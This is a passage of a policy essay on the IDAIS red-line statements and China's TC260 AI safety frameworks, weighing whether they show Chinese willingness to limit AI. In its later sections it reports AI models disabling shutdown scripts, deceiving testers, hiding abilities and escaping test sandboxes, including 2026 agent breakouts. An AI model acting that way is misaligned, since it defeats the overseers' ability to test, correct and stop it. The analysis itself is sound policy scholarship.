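The published list has 24 names, 13 of them people with careers in mainland China. At Ditchley it had been four of nineteen.

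| | Mainland China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academies | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan (Tsinghua); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences); Yang Yaodong (Peking University) | Geoffrey Hinton and Gillian Hadfield (Toronto); Yoshua Bengio (Montreal); Stuart Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley); Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT); Robert Trager and Toby Ord (Oxford); Kwok-Yan Lam (Nanyang Technological University, Singapore) |
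| State-backed laboratory | HongJiang Zhang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (founding chairman, chairman and director of BAAI) | None |
| Companies and investors | Zhang Peng (chief executive, Zhipu AI); Li Hang (head of research, ByteDance); Tian Tian (chief executive, RealAI); Tian Suning (founder, China Broadband Capital) | None |
| Former diplomat | Fu Ying | None |
| Non-profit organisations | None | Adam Gleave (FAR.AI); Fynn Heide (Safe AI Forum) |

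These are the names that IDAIS gives. Another version of the list adds Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum.

The chief executive of one Chinese AI developer and the head of research at another signed in Beijing, but nobody from a leading Western developer did. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the race argument alone. Location partly explains it, because BAAI was the local partner for the meeting and supplied three of the signatures, and Chinese executives could attend far more easily than Californian ones.

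The Safe AI Forum, which Heide and McGurk founded after working on the Ditchley meeting, organised both meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI and later became independent, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, recommended two grants to it totalling $1,167,513. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists another $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $450,000 more in 2025 and 2026, too late to have paid for either 2024 meeting.

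None of these donors is Chinese, which makes it difficult to describe IDAIS as a Chinese influence campaign. Skeptics can still object that donors worried about extreme risks from AI paid an organisation to find scientists who would sign a statement about those risks, so it is unsurprising that it found some. The grant records don't show what BAAI contributed to the Beijing meeting.

### The session with officials

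On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. They also discussed existential risk. According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), "officials expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". FAR.AI did not name or quote any of them, and it had an interest in reporting a warm reception. No official seems to have publicly described the session.

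The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* described the presence of officials as "a signal of tacit official endorsement for the forum and its outcomes". The claim about the forum is reasonable, because a state-backed laboratory would be unlikely to invite foreign scientists to discuss extinction with senior officials without approval from someone in authority. The claim about its outcomes is weaker. According to FAR.AI, the scientists reached their consensus on the first day and the officials heard the proposal on the second. Listening to a finished proposal commits an official to very little and may only be a courtesy.

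Zhang Ya-Qin made a stronger claim in September. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' account of the Venice meeting, quotes him as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the IDAIS statements as a reference in drawing up policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he was also one of the conveners, and he did not name any policy. Checking his claim would mean looking for the influence in the Chinese documents themselves.

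A public discussion in Beijing later in March provides better evidence of what some of the signatories thought. A Chinese science organisation hosted it, and the speakers included Xue Lan, HongJiang Zhang and Li Hang. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), an article by an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives a translation.

Zhang told the audience that safety takes up 95% of research and development spending on equipment for nuclear power plants. He asked whether the share for AI should not then be "10% or 15%", "because this technology may also lead to human extinction". He raised extinction unprompted before a Chinese audience, but he had just signed a call for a third, more than twice the share he suggested.

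Li was more concerned with catching up. When he first saw Sora, OpenAI's video generator, he felt that ByteDance "needed to do things quickly because the competition is very fierce now". He compared AI development to an arms race in which OpenAI was a step ahead, and said that Chinese businesses and universities should work harder to close the gap. He could hold these views and still sign sincerely, since the red lines forbid particular capabilities and leave plenty of room to compete below them. But Americans can learn almost nothing from his signature about whether ByteDance would slow down.

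Xue wanted a global mechanism for preventing risks as soon as possible but admitted that it was "not easy to actually implement these measures". He also favoured open-source models, which is hard to reconcile with the Beijing demand that governments be able to stop the distribution of dangerous models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### What Venice added

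The Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen, hosted the third meeting at its building in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. About 32 people signed the resulting statement, including twelve from mainland China, eight of whom had also signed in Beijing. The other four were Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI; He Tianxing, a young Tsinghua professor; and Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic also signed. ByteDance was not listed this time.

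IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) takes the term "public good" from economics. It means something that nobody can easily be kept from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish, like street lighting. Countries tend to underfund public goods because each would rather let others pay. The scientists had already used the same phrase in the IDAIS (2023) statement from Ditchley.

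The label fits some parts of AI safety better than others. If one laboratory discovers how to keep an advanced system under control and publishes the method, everyone benefits, and one country could fund the work alone. But avoiding catastrophe requires restraint from every developer capable of causing one. Economists call this a weakest-link good, because the least careful participant determines how much of it everyone gets. People who believe the race argument make much the same point when they complain that American caution is useless if China is reckless. They conclude that America should not bother to be cautious, whereas the signatories concluded that countries needed an agreement.

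In the short run, the Venice statement calls on states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". A government could agree to this and still continue the race. The signatories also wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe, but only "in the longer term".

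The Venice statement's new practical proposals begin with emergency preparedness. The measures agreed in Beijing were meant to stop a system from crossing a red line, but the signatories had not said what to do if prevention failed. Gillian Hadfield raised this problem with Meaghan Tobin, who covered the Venice meeting for The New York Times. If somebody detected a model starting to improve itself, Hadfield asked, "who are you going to call?" The Venice signatories wanted each country to have an authority that could detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would meet in an international body and commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and agreeing in advance on warning signs and contingency plans.

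The Venice statement next proposed a safety assurance framework, which turned the burden of proof agreed in Beijing into a procedure. Governments would set *early-warning thresholds*, capability levels at which a model might be approaching a red line. Models below a threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, the developer would have to submit a *safety case*, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and states could require outside experts to approve it before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring would continue after release, and a system would shut down safely if it was running in conditions its safety case did not cover.

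The signatories asked for a safety case because they thought testing gave only a rough picture of a model. For example, a model that breaches a red line in 0.3% of cases would still pass 1,000 independent tests about one time in twenty (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). In a million uses, it would breach the line about 3,000 times. This calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which a deceptive model would not.

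The last proposal was research on verification. At Beijing the signatories had wanted an international audit of national rules, but such an audit would not show whether a country's laboratories obey them. In Venice they called for techniques that would let one state check another's claims about its training runs and safety measures without exposing commercial secrets. Their examples included independent audits, software that records what a system did, and mechanisms built into AI chips. This addition matters most for the race argument, because a government that distrusts its rival has little use for a promise it cannot check. The signatories did not claim that such methods were ready, and asked for money to develop them.

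Copies of the statement differ on how large the research funds should become. In the unofficial copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. In the text printed in Gardels's Noema Magazine article, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they should grow to a third. The copies also define a safety case differently. In Noema's version, it has to demonstrate "a low probability of harm", with no mention of convincing the scientific community.

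The text also circulated in China. On 18 September Zhang Ya-Qin's institute at Tsinghua reprinted the Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024), a Chinese-language announcement. It kept the warning that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

### How Western writers used the two texts

The signatories in Beijing wrote that scientists and governments had helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe in the depths of the Cold War, and that humanity needed to coordinate again. The Financial Times opened its report of 18 March with this comparison, writing that the risks required "global co-operation similar to the cold war effort to avoid nuclear conflict". Among the smaller outlets that followed, Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024) summarised the message as "China and the West must work together", and quoted Toby Ord,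 who had attended, on the "remarkable agreement" there. Digital Watch's *Western and Chinese researchers identify ‘red lines’ to prevent AI existential risks* repeated the Cold War comparison for readers who follow internet policy.

After the Venice meeting, Gardels made the fullest comparison between IDAIS and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 onwards. He credited Pugwash with influence on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He thought only the "ethical weight" of disinterested scientists had a chance of correcting a situation in which the most ambitious and least cautious people control AI. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting and so had reason to praise it, also claimed that it had produced the "first-ever consensus" between East and West on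 regulating AI as a global public good. That claim overlooks the earlier meeting at Ditchley.

The history does show that rivals who distrust each other can still agree on limits. But the three treaties date from 1963, 1968 and 1972, six to fifteen years after the first Pugwash meeting. The Venice signatories wrote that many experts expected AI at or above human level to arrive "imminently". If those experts are right, an agreement that took as long would come too late. Scientists also did not achieve the treaties by themselves. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and both superpowers kept building weapons throughout.

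Tobin's report was more guarded. Tobin presented the signatories' case for global oversight and Bengio's recollection that American and Soviet scientists talked at the height of the Cold War, then quoted Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who had not taken part. Sheehan said each government feared that if it slowed down for safety, the other would "zoom ahead". This extends the race argument to China's government. If Sheehan is right, officials in Beijing may be as sceptical of a statement signed by Hinton and Bengio as officials in Washington are of one signed by Yao.

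In May 2024, between the two meetings, Brian Tse told ministers at the AI Seoul Summit that scientists in Beijing had "reached a consensus on five red lines". He concluded that there was "an urgent need to broker consensus" among governments. Tse runs Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that Lao Mein had singled out a year earlier as the only significant one in its field. His proposal had three pillars: the red lines, a network of testing centres that could warn when a model anywhere in the world approached one, and agreed responses once it did, such as compulsory safety research and human oversight until the developer had shown the model to be safe. The Venice signatories proposed something similar four months later.

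To show that China was doing its part, Tse pointed to a government-affiliated think tank and two government-funded laboratories that were already testing models for risks such as cyberattacks. This was better evidence than the Chinese signatures, which he did not use to prove anything about China. The only participant he named was Bengio.

Policy papers or testimony from 2024 that cite either text against the race argument are hard to find. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) came to a compatible conclusion, urging Britain's foreign secretary to raise AI safety on a visit to Beijing because it was one of the few areas where the two countries could cooperate. But that is an argument for talks, and someone who thinks China would never accept limits can agree with it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the general inference from scientists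 to the state, but cautiously, claiming that the comments of leading intellectuals "can provide clues" to what might happen in Chinese policy.

In 2024 most of these writers used the statements to argue that governments should cooperate. Apart from the Financial Times's remark about tacit endorsement, they said little about whether China would do so, though only the claim that it would is an answer to the race argument.

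### Vague lines that bind nobody

Few critics seem to have addressed the two statements directly. The clearest published complaint came from the science and technology website Futurism, which found the Venice text "relatively vague on what these exact risks are and how they may come about". It also noted that nobody had said whether the proposed international bodies would be part of the United Nations. Sheehan's remark to Tobin was about the two governments, not the text. The objections below therefore go further than anything a named critic is known to have written about these statements.

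The Beijing red lines are vague because they depend on the words "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently", which the signatories did not define. Two regulators could disagree in good faith about whether a model that saves a trained biologist two weeks' work substantially increases his ability to design a weapon. The registration threshold also has no number, although President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Venice statement introduced early-warning thresholds but did not specify them either.

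Vague wording makes the signatures weaker evidence that the signatories would accept a real constraint, because more people can sign a vague prohibition while expecting it never to apply to them. A Chinese executive who thinks his models are nowhere near helping anyone to "substantially" improve a weapon gives up nothing by signing, so he is about as likely to sign whether or not he would accept a real constraint.

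The signatories acknowledged in the text itself that the lines were not yet operational, and called for ways to measure them before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. In Venice they repeated that scientists needed to build further consensus on risks and red lines. Fu Hongyu, who directs AI governance at Alibaba's research institute and took no part in the dialogues, gave Tobin a reason for patience, saying that this was "not like regulating a mature technology".

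Precise red lines have been slow to emerge. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a later discussion whose participants sorted possible red lines into seven domains, from manipulation to autonomous weapons. The specific lines had notable support but not full consensus. Meanwhile, the term has stretched to cover concerns as different as layoffs and self-replication. At the Boao Forum, a conference on the island of Hainan, Xue Lan has since called for clear red lines on AI applications, and the South China Morning Post reported another speaker's concern about companies using AI simply to cut labour costs.

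Stuart Russell, who signed both texts, gave a more forceful reply at a later briefing on a separate appeal for red lines. The Verge Today quoted him as saying that developers can comply "by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". He compared them with the builders of nuclear power plants. The argument works because it puts the burden of proof on developers. If they must show that a system will stay within a line, regulators don't need to describe every possible breach beforehand, and doubt counts against the developer.

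This answers part of the objection, but somebody still has to decide when the proof is good enough. The standard in the Venice text, an analysis that would convince "the scientific community", assumes that the community agrees. Some AI researchers take extinction seriously and others think the idea absurd, so a safety case that satisfied the second group might not convince the first.

The texts cover enforcement in more detail than the objection suggests. National regulators would license and inspect, an international body would set standards, and countries that fell short would lose access to markets. But the texts name no institution, and no government had agreed to create one. Campaigners for red lines accept this. At the briefing where Russell spoke, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said that voluntary pledges were not enough and that the world would eventually need an independent institution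 "with teeth".

The signatories were private persons and could not bind a state, which is the remaining objection. They never claimed otherwise, and they addressed their demands to governments. Bengio defends unofficial talks between scientists by arguing that they can prepare the ground for governments, as he believes they did in the Cold War. Zhang Ya-Qin argues that governments were already drawing on the statements.

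The objection seriously weakens the claim that the red lines are a Chinese commitment, but it hardly affects their use as evidence of what thirteen prominent people believe. It also applies only partly to the signatories Zhang Peng, who ran Zhipu AI, and Wang Zhongyuan, who ran BAAI, because each had some power over what his organisation built and how it spent its budget. They could have announced that they would register their next model voluntarily or move towards spending a third of their research money on safety. The Beijing statement asks all developers to do such things, but no signatory promised in it to go first.

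## The argument that scientists' concern was reaching the Party

Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that Beijing had used the IDAIS statements in drawing up policy implied that the scientists' worries had reached China's leaders. A few weeks earlier, in August 2024, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment had published a similar but more careful argument.

### From professors to the plenum

Sheehan begins with a few elite scientists. His early example is the 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and others, who argued that if an AI improved itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and people had not prepared countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Western researchers had already made the same argument, and Sheehan considers the paper notable mainly because Gao sat on several high-level government advisory bodies.

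He then shows how the concern spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Senior scientists raised the subject more often and more urgently, and in June 2023 BAAI held a full-day forum on the safety of frontier AI. University groups published more technical papers on keeping advanced models robust and in line with human intentions. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024, and in May the company became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit.

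The argument that scientists' concern reaches the state depends on advisory bodies, whose members tend to be academics. Some wording about human control seems to have reached the leadership this way. The science ministry's expert committee used it in 2021, and Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative with almost the same words in October 2023. Sheehan concluded that the top leadership had now endorsed the principle of human control.

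If so, the joint statements with Western scientists played little part in it. The committee wrote the phrase two years before the meeting at Ditchley Park, and Xi's initiative appeared in the same month as the Ditchley statement. The signatures would then show that people with access to ministries had these worries, but not how the ministries learned of them. The phrase is also so general that Xi's drafters could have come up with it independently.

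Sheehan's strongest evidence was the decision of the Third Plenum in July 2024. Top Party leaders hold this meeting about once every five years to set economic and social policy. In the Party's official English translation, they called on the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more direct translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which sounds more like a plan to regulate.

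It is unclear which kind of *anquan* the clause means, so Sheehan used the context to interpret it. The clause appears in the decision's national security section, in a subsection that also covers disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. The leaders dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan inferred that they were thinking of large-scale threats to public safety, and was confident that they did not mean censorship.

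The context supports his confidence about censorship but doesn't show which threats they did mean. The preceding clause is about cybersecurity, so hackers attacking AI systems would fit about as well as AI systems escaping human control. The Party's own commentaries did not settle the matter. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "norms of international relations" but not loss of control, while an article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large models controllable.

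Sheehan shows that scientists spoke first and that official language later moved towards theirs. That would fit the scientists having persuaded officials, but also both groups reacting to ChatGPT, or officials not wanting to be left out after watching Britain and America set up AI safety institutes. Sheehan called the picture mixed and thought any binding international agreement "a long shot". He said he would watch for new or stronger safety institutions, and suggested that regulators might one day require developers to test for such dangers.

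### Collecting quotations from both countries

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched public statements for the same concern. They started with the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, used it to find related terms, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment", and collected statements that contained them. They gave priority to officials and to academics at institutions that regularly advise the government. For the American half, they concentrated on policymakers and on testimony to bodies such as Congress.

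They concluded that experts in both countries worried about AI systems that rapidly improve themselves or escape human control. They included seven Chinese quotations on safety and security. In one, Zhang Ya-Qin compares AI with nuclear technology and wonders whether humankind would have been better off never discovering uranium. In another, from 2020, Fang Binxing warns of disaster if AI systems become willing to harm people to defend their own "right to survive". Fang is best known as the architect of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system.

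Three of the seven passages come from a set of requirements for generative AI by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In one, the committee tells companies to be cautious about models that can deceive humans or replicate or modify themselves. In the other two, which are about censorship, it lists content that violates "core Socialist values" and tells companies to suspend anyone who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

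None of the seven quotations comes from a Party leader. Wasil and Durgin describe the Chinese scholars who fear existential risk as an "influential minority", but later write that major technical officials and policymakers in both countries have acknowledged extreme risks. Their Chinese quotations better support the first, more modest description.

Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their search could have suggested that China was unconcerned only if it had found none. Like a list of signatures, a collection made this way cannot show how many of the speakers' colleagues disagree, how the danger ranks among an official's other worries, or what leaders say in private. Wasil and Durgin admit that their method was subjective and that they saw only public statements.

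They quote the same paper by Gao and Huang on an intelligence explosion that Sheehan used, and they reprint passages from the IDAIS statements. Adding their collection to Sheehan's article and the signatures therefore counts some of the same people twice.

The American quotations show how poorly such a collection can predict policy. They include statements by a congressman and several senators who took catastrophic risk seriously in 2024. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that by the following year President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". The quotations would have misled a reader in Beijing who took them as a sign that Washington was about to restrain its companies.

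### Comparing whole documents

Siddiqui and colleagues avoided part of this problem by analysing policy documents instead of picking out statements of concern. In April 2024 they gathered 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or remedy they discussed, then rated the overlap between the two countries' positions as strong, moderate or weak. They left out international declarations, including the Bletchley declaration that China had signed, because they wanted to know what each country told domestic audiences.

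The researchers found strong overlap on only two risks, both rather mundane, which were unreliable systems and users having too little information about the systems they use. Overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate. Drafters in both countries mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but the Chinese drafters tended to treat them as a kind of forbidden content. One state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals in the same test category as gambling and pornography. The researchers found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but called these "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S."

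This finding is evidence against the view that the scientists' fears had already reached Chinese policy by early 2024. It is more credible because Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and would presumably have preferred to find more agreement. Still, the researchers had no formal measure of how consistently they coded the passages. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump later rescinded. The researchers also collected the documents three months before the plenum and five months before TC260 published its first general framework on AI safety.

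### Three editions of one framework

TC260 published that framework on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guides the committee's work on it. The framework lists risks and gives advice on dealing with them, and companies have no legal duty to follow it.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ends its list of 26 risks with the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans", in the committee's own English wording. A Reuters report carried by NDTV gives a slightly more tentative version of the warning, that such a future "could not be ruled out". The framework classes this as an ethical risk and lists it after discrimination and changing attitudes to employment and fertility.

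Four of the five Beijing red lines have a counterpart in this text: self-replication, power seeking, help for non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, and automated cyberattacks. Only the deception of regulators is missing. The resemblance fits Zhang Ya-Qin's claim, but TC260 had already warned about deception and self-replication in its February 2024 requirements for generative AI, shortly before the Beijing meeting, so it clearly didn't need the red lines to think of these dangers.

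In the September 2025 edition, according to NDTV, the drafters added that AI might make a sudden "leap" in intelligence before it began to seek resources and power. They also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found remedies in the framework, including "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. They thought it was meant mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, and the first edition had already led to work on Chinese technical standards. But both editions came with an official English translation.

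Chinese experts then explained the new edition to the public. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Wang's explanation of official policy on an official website is better evidence of a link between scientists and regulators than a professor's signature on a statement drafted with foreigners.

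The third edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* appeared on 14 September 2026. Its preface says that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people need to be alert to the possibility that the speed and direction of this development will escape human control. The framework calls for work on shared rules for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The 2024 edition promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The corresponding list in the 2026 edition includes threats to human survival and development.

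They also no longer treat disobedient AI as only a distant prospect. Near the start of the catalogue, they list flaws of AI models that include taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving testers, hiding abilities and refusing instructions. This covers the red line that was missing in 2024. A separate box cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, and others that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

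These additions probably owe more to recent accidents than to the statements scientists had signed. In July 2026 escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and in August Kimi K3, the Chinese model that had alarmed Sacks, got past a British testing sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. An official could have drawn that lesson from the news without ever having heard of IDAIS.

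The regulator also had institutional reasons to keep revising the text. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual editions as a way for it to keep its influence over AI policy. By 2026 the framework was also useful abroad. The day after the third edition came out, a foreign ministry spokesman cited it when reporters asked about American warnings on AI (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). Both motives would have given the drafters a reason to write about loss of control even if senior leaders had little interest in it, though neither means that the drafters were insincere.

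### The objection that *anquan* means political security first

Skeptics can accept that many Chinese scientists are worried and still argue that the Party makes the decisions and mainly wants political security from AI *anquan*. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, made a detailed case for this in July 2025. He was answering Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." He was claiming much more than Sheehan, who had written that it was still unclear which risks the Party had in mind.

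Colville's main evidence is a standard for generative AI that the internet regulator released in March 2025, to take effect that November. It requires developers to guard against 31 risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability, are at the top of the list. Developers must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions to check their models' answers, and update it at least once a month. Companies cannot legally launch a model in China until it has met the regulator's standards.

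Sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies helped to write test whether a model will agree that advocating human rights can threaten state power and that Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standard. Colville takes this as a sign of what the companies and the state primarily mean by "safety".

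He also tested three Chinese chatbots by asking them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised the government's efforts. When asked about the democratisation of Taiwan, Zhipu's model answered that there was no such thing.

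The standard is strong evidence about the state's priorities, because it determines what companies must do before they can sell anything. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of politically sensitive content has been "the core driver of China's binding AI regulations to date". Both sides therefore accept that censorship comes first in the binding rules, but they disagree about how much weight to give the other concerns.

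The chatbot tests are weaker evidence. Asking three models a few questions is enough to show that the censorship works, which hardly anyone disputed, but it has no bearing on whether officials also fear loss of control. An American chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb likewise doesn't show that its developer is unconcerned about AI escaping human control. The overlap between the pledge and the standard is also ambiguous, because a Chinese AI company has every reason to help write the rules it will have to follow, whatever its engineers privately mean by safety.

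The history of the standard supports Colville more strongly. The standard appears to succeed the requirements in which Wasil and Durgin found the warning about self-replication alongside the rules on socialist values. Siddiqui and colleagues note that TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in an early version of those requirements but removed the passage from a later draft. The political content stayed in the final standard. Perhaps the drafters removed the weapons passage only because they thought nobody yet had a reliable test for those risks, but they evidently considered political answers testable and important enough to require 2,000 questions.

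### Whether a censor can also fear losing control

Concern about ideological control can coexist with concern about AI catastrophe. TC260 put both into the same requirements in 2024, and the 2024 framework lists threats to "ideological security" as well as AI that seizes power. Its drafters also counted American-style export controls on chips among the safety risks, because *anquan* is broad enough to cover them. Fang Binxing spent much of his career building censorship tools and also warned that AI might turn on people.

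The Party's concern about political control might strengthen its concern about AI safety. Sheehan and Singer say one of the Party's fears is that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". A government that cares what a chatbot says about Taiwan would surely also care if it could not shut the chatbot down. Its fear would be partly political but no less sincere, and a shutdown mechanism built for political reasons could still prevent an accident.

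In practice, though, developers have to divide their attention between the two concerns. A model could answer all 2,000 questions to the censors' satisfaction and still disable its own shutdown script, because filtering forbidden words doesn't prevent that. A company with a small safety team will assign it to the tests a product must pass before launch. So even if the Party's leaders worry about both, Chinese developers may devote most of their effort to censorship, which has little to do with catastrophe.

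Scientists do not decide policy, but the line between advising and deciding is less sharp than that objection suggests. TC260 brought together research institutes, specialist government bodies and companies to write the 2026 framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Researchers therefore help to draft official texts as well as sign unofficial ones. The leadership then chooses which parts become compulsory, and up to 2025 it had mostly chosen the parts about content.

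Three consecutive editions are also weaker evidence than three independent sources would be. Suppose a reader puts the probability that Party leaders are seriously worried about loss of control at 20%, and thinks each edition is twice as likely to contain its warning if they are. If the editions were independent, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 2:1, or 67%. But a committee that revises its own text every year will tend to keep last year's warning whatever the leaders think. If the second and third editions are only 1.2 times as likely to contain their warnings if the leaders are worried, the estimate rises to about 42%. The 2026 edition probably warrants a higher ratio than 1.2, since the drafters substantially expanded the warning. Xi's repetition of the line about human control in a July 2026 speech is also evidence of concern, because he speaks for the leadership in a way no committee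 can.

None of this makes it much more likely that China would accept limits on what its companies build. A government would want circuit breakers and obedient agents whether it meant to race ahead with AI it could control or was ready to slow down. In the 2026 framework, TC260 still calls promoting innovation the first priority, and it recommends monitoring, early warning, emergency response and regulatory sandboxes where developers can test new technology under supervision. In *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA describes Chinese policymakers as generally seeing AI as powerful but governable, and quotes Brian Tse of Concordia AI as saying that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

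The framework is still voluntary. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Government departments have started to go further with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

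China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, Outlook India reports. This comes close to the kind of regulation Sheehan had in mind in 2024. If the final text requires developers to prove they can stop an agent that resists, Colville's argument, which rests on the binding rules, will be much weaker. But TC260 has dropped a catastrophic risk between drafts before and could do so again.

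## China's AI safety association and company pledges as a test of the words

None of the executives who signed the Beijing statement promised in it to be the first to follow its demands. Skeptics can therefore dismiss the signatures as empty, since people who didn't mean it could have signed just as easily. Looking at what the signatories and their institutions did next can test this objection, at least in part.

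### What a costly action would look like

An action is good evidence of sincerity if it requires a sacrifice that an insincere person wouldn't make. Founding an institute with no budget requires little more sacrifice than signing a letter. Delaying a finished model for a month requires a large one, because rivals will use the month to win customers. A company also makes a large sacrifice when it publishes results that make its own model look dangerous, or lets outside auditors block a release.

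Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain company would hold back a dangerous model. If 90% of companies willing to do so would sign a safety pledge, and 80% of unwilling ones would also sign for the publicity, the company's signature raises the reader's estimate only to 22%. If 30% of willing companies delay a release for safety reasons in a given year, and only 5% of unwilling ones do, a single delay raises the estimate from 20% to 60%. A year without a delay lowers it from 20% only to about 16%, because even a willing company may not have built a model dangerous enough to delay.

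Actions that require sacrifice are also hard to interpret if the actor was not free to choose. Alex Colville argues in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the Party's aim of using AI to strengthen the nation seriously constrains individual Chinese companies and scientists. A sincere executive might therefore do nothing. If a regulator ordered a delay, it would reveal little about the company's own attitude. But it would be excellent evidence on whether the Chinese state will limit what its companies build, which is the question that matters most to the race argument.

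### How China got its safety institute

The signatories' most visible achievement is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

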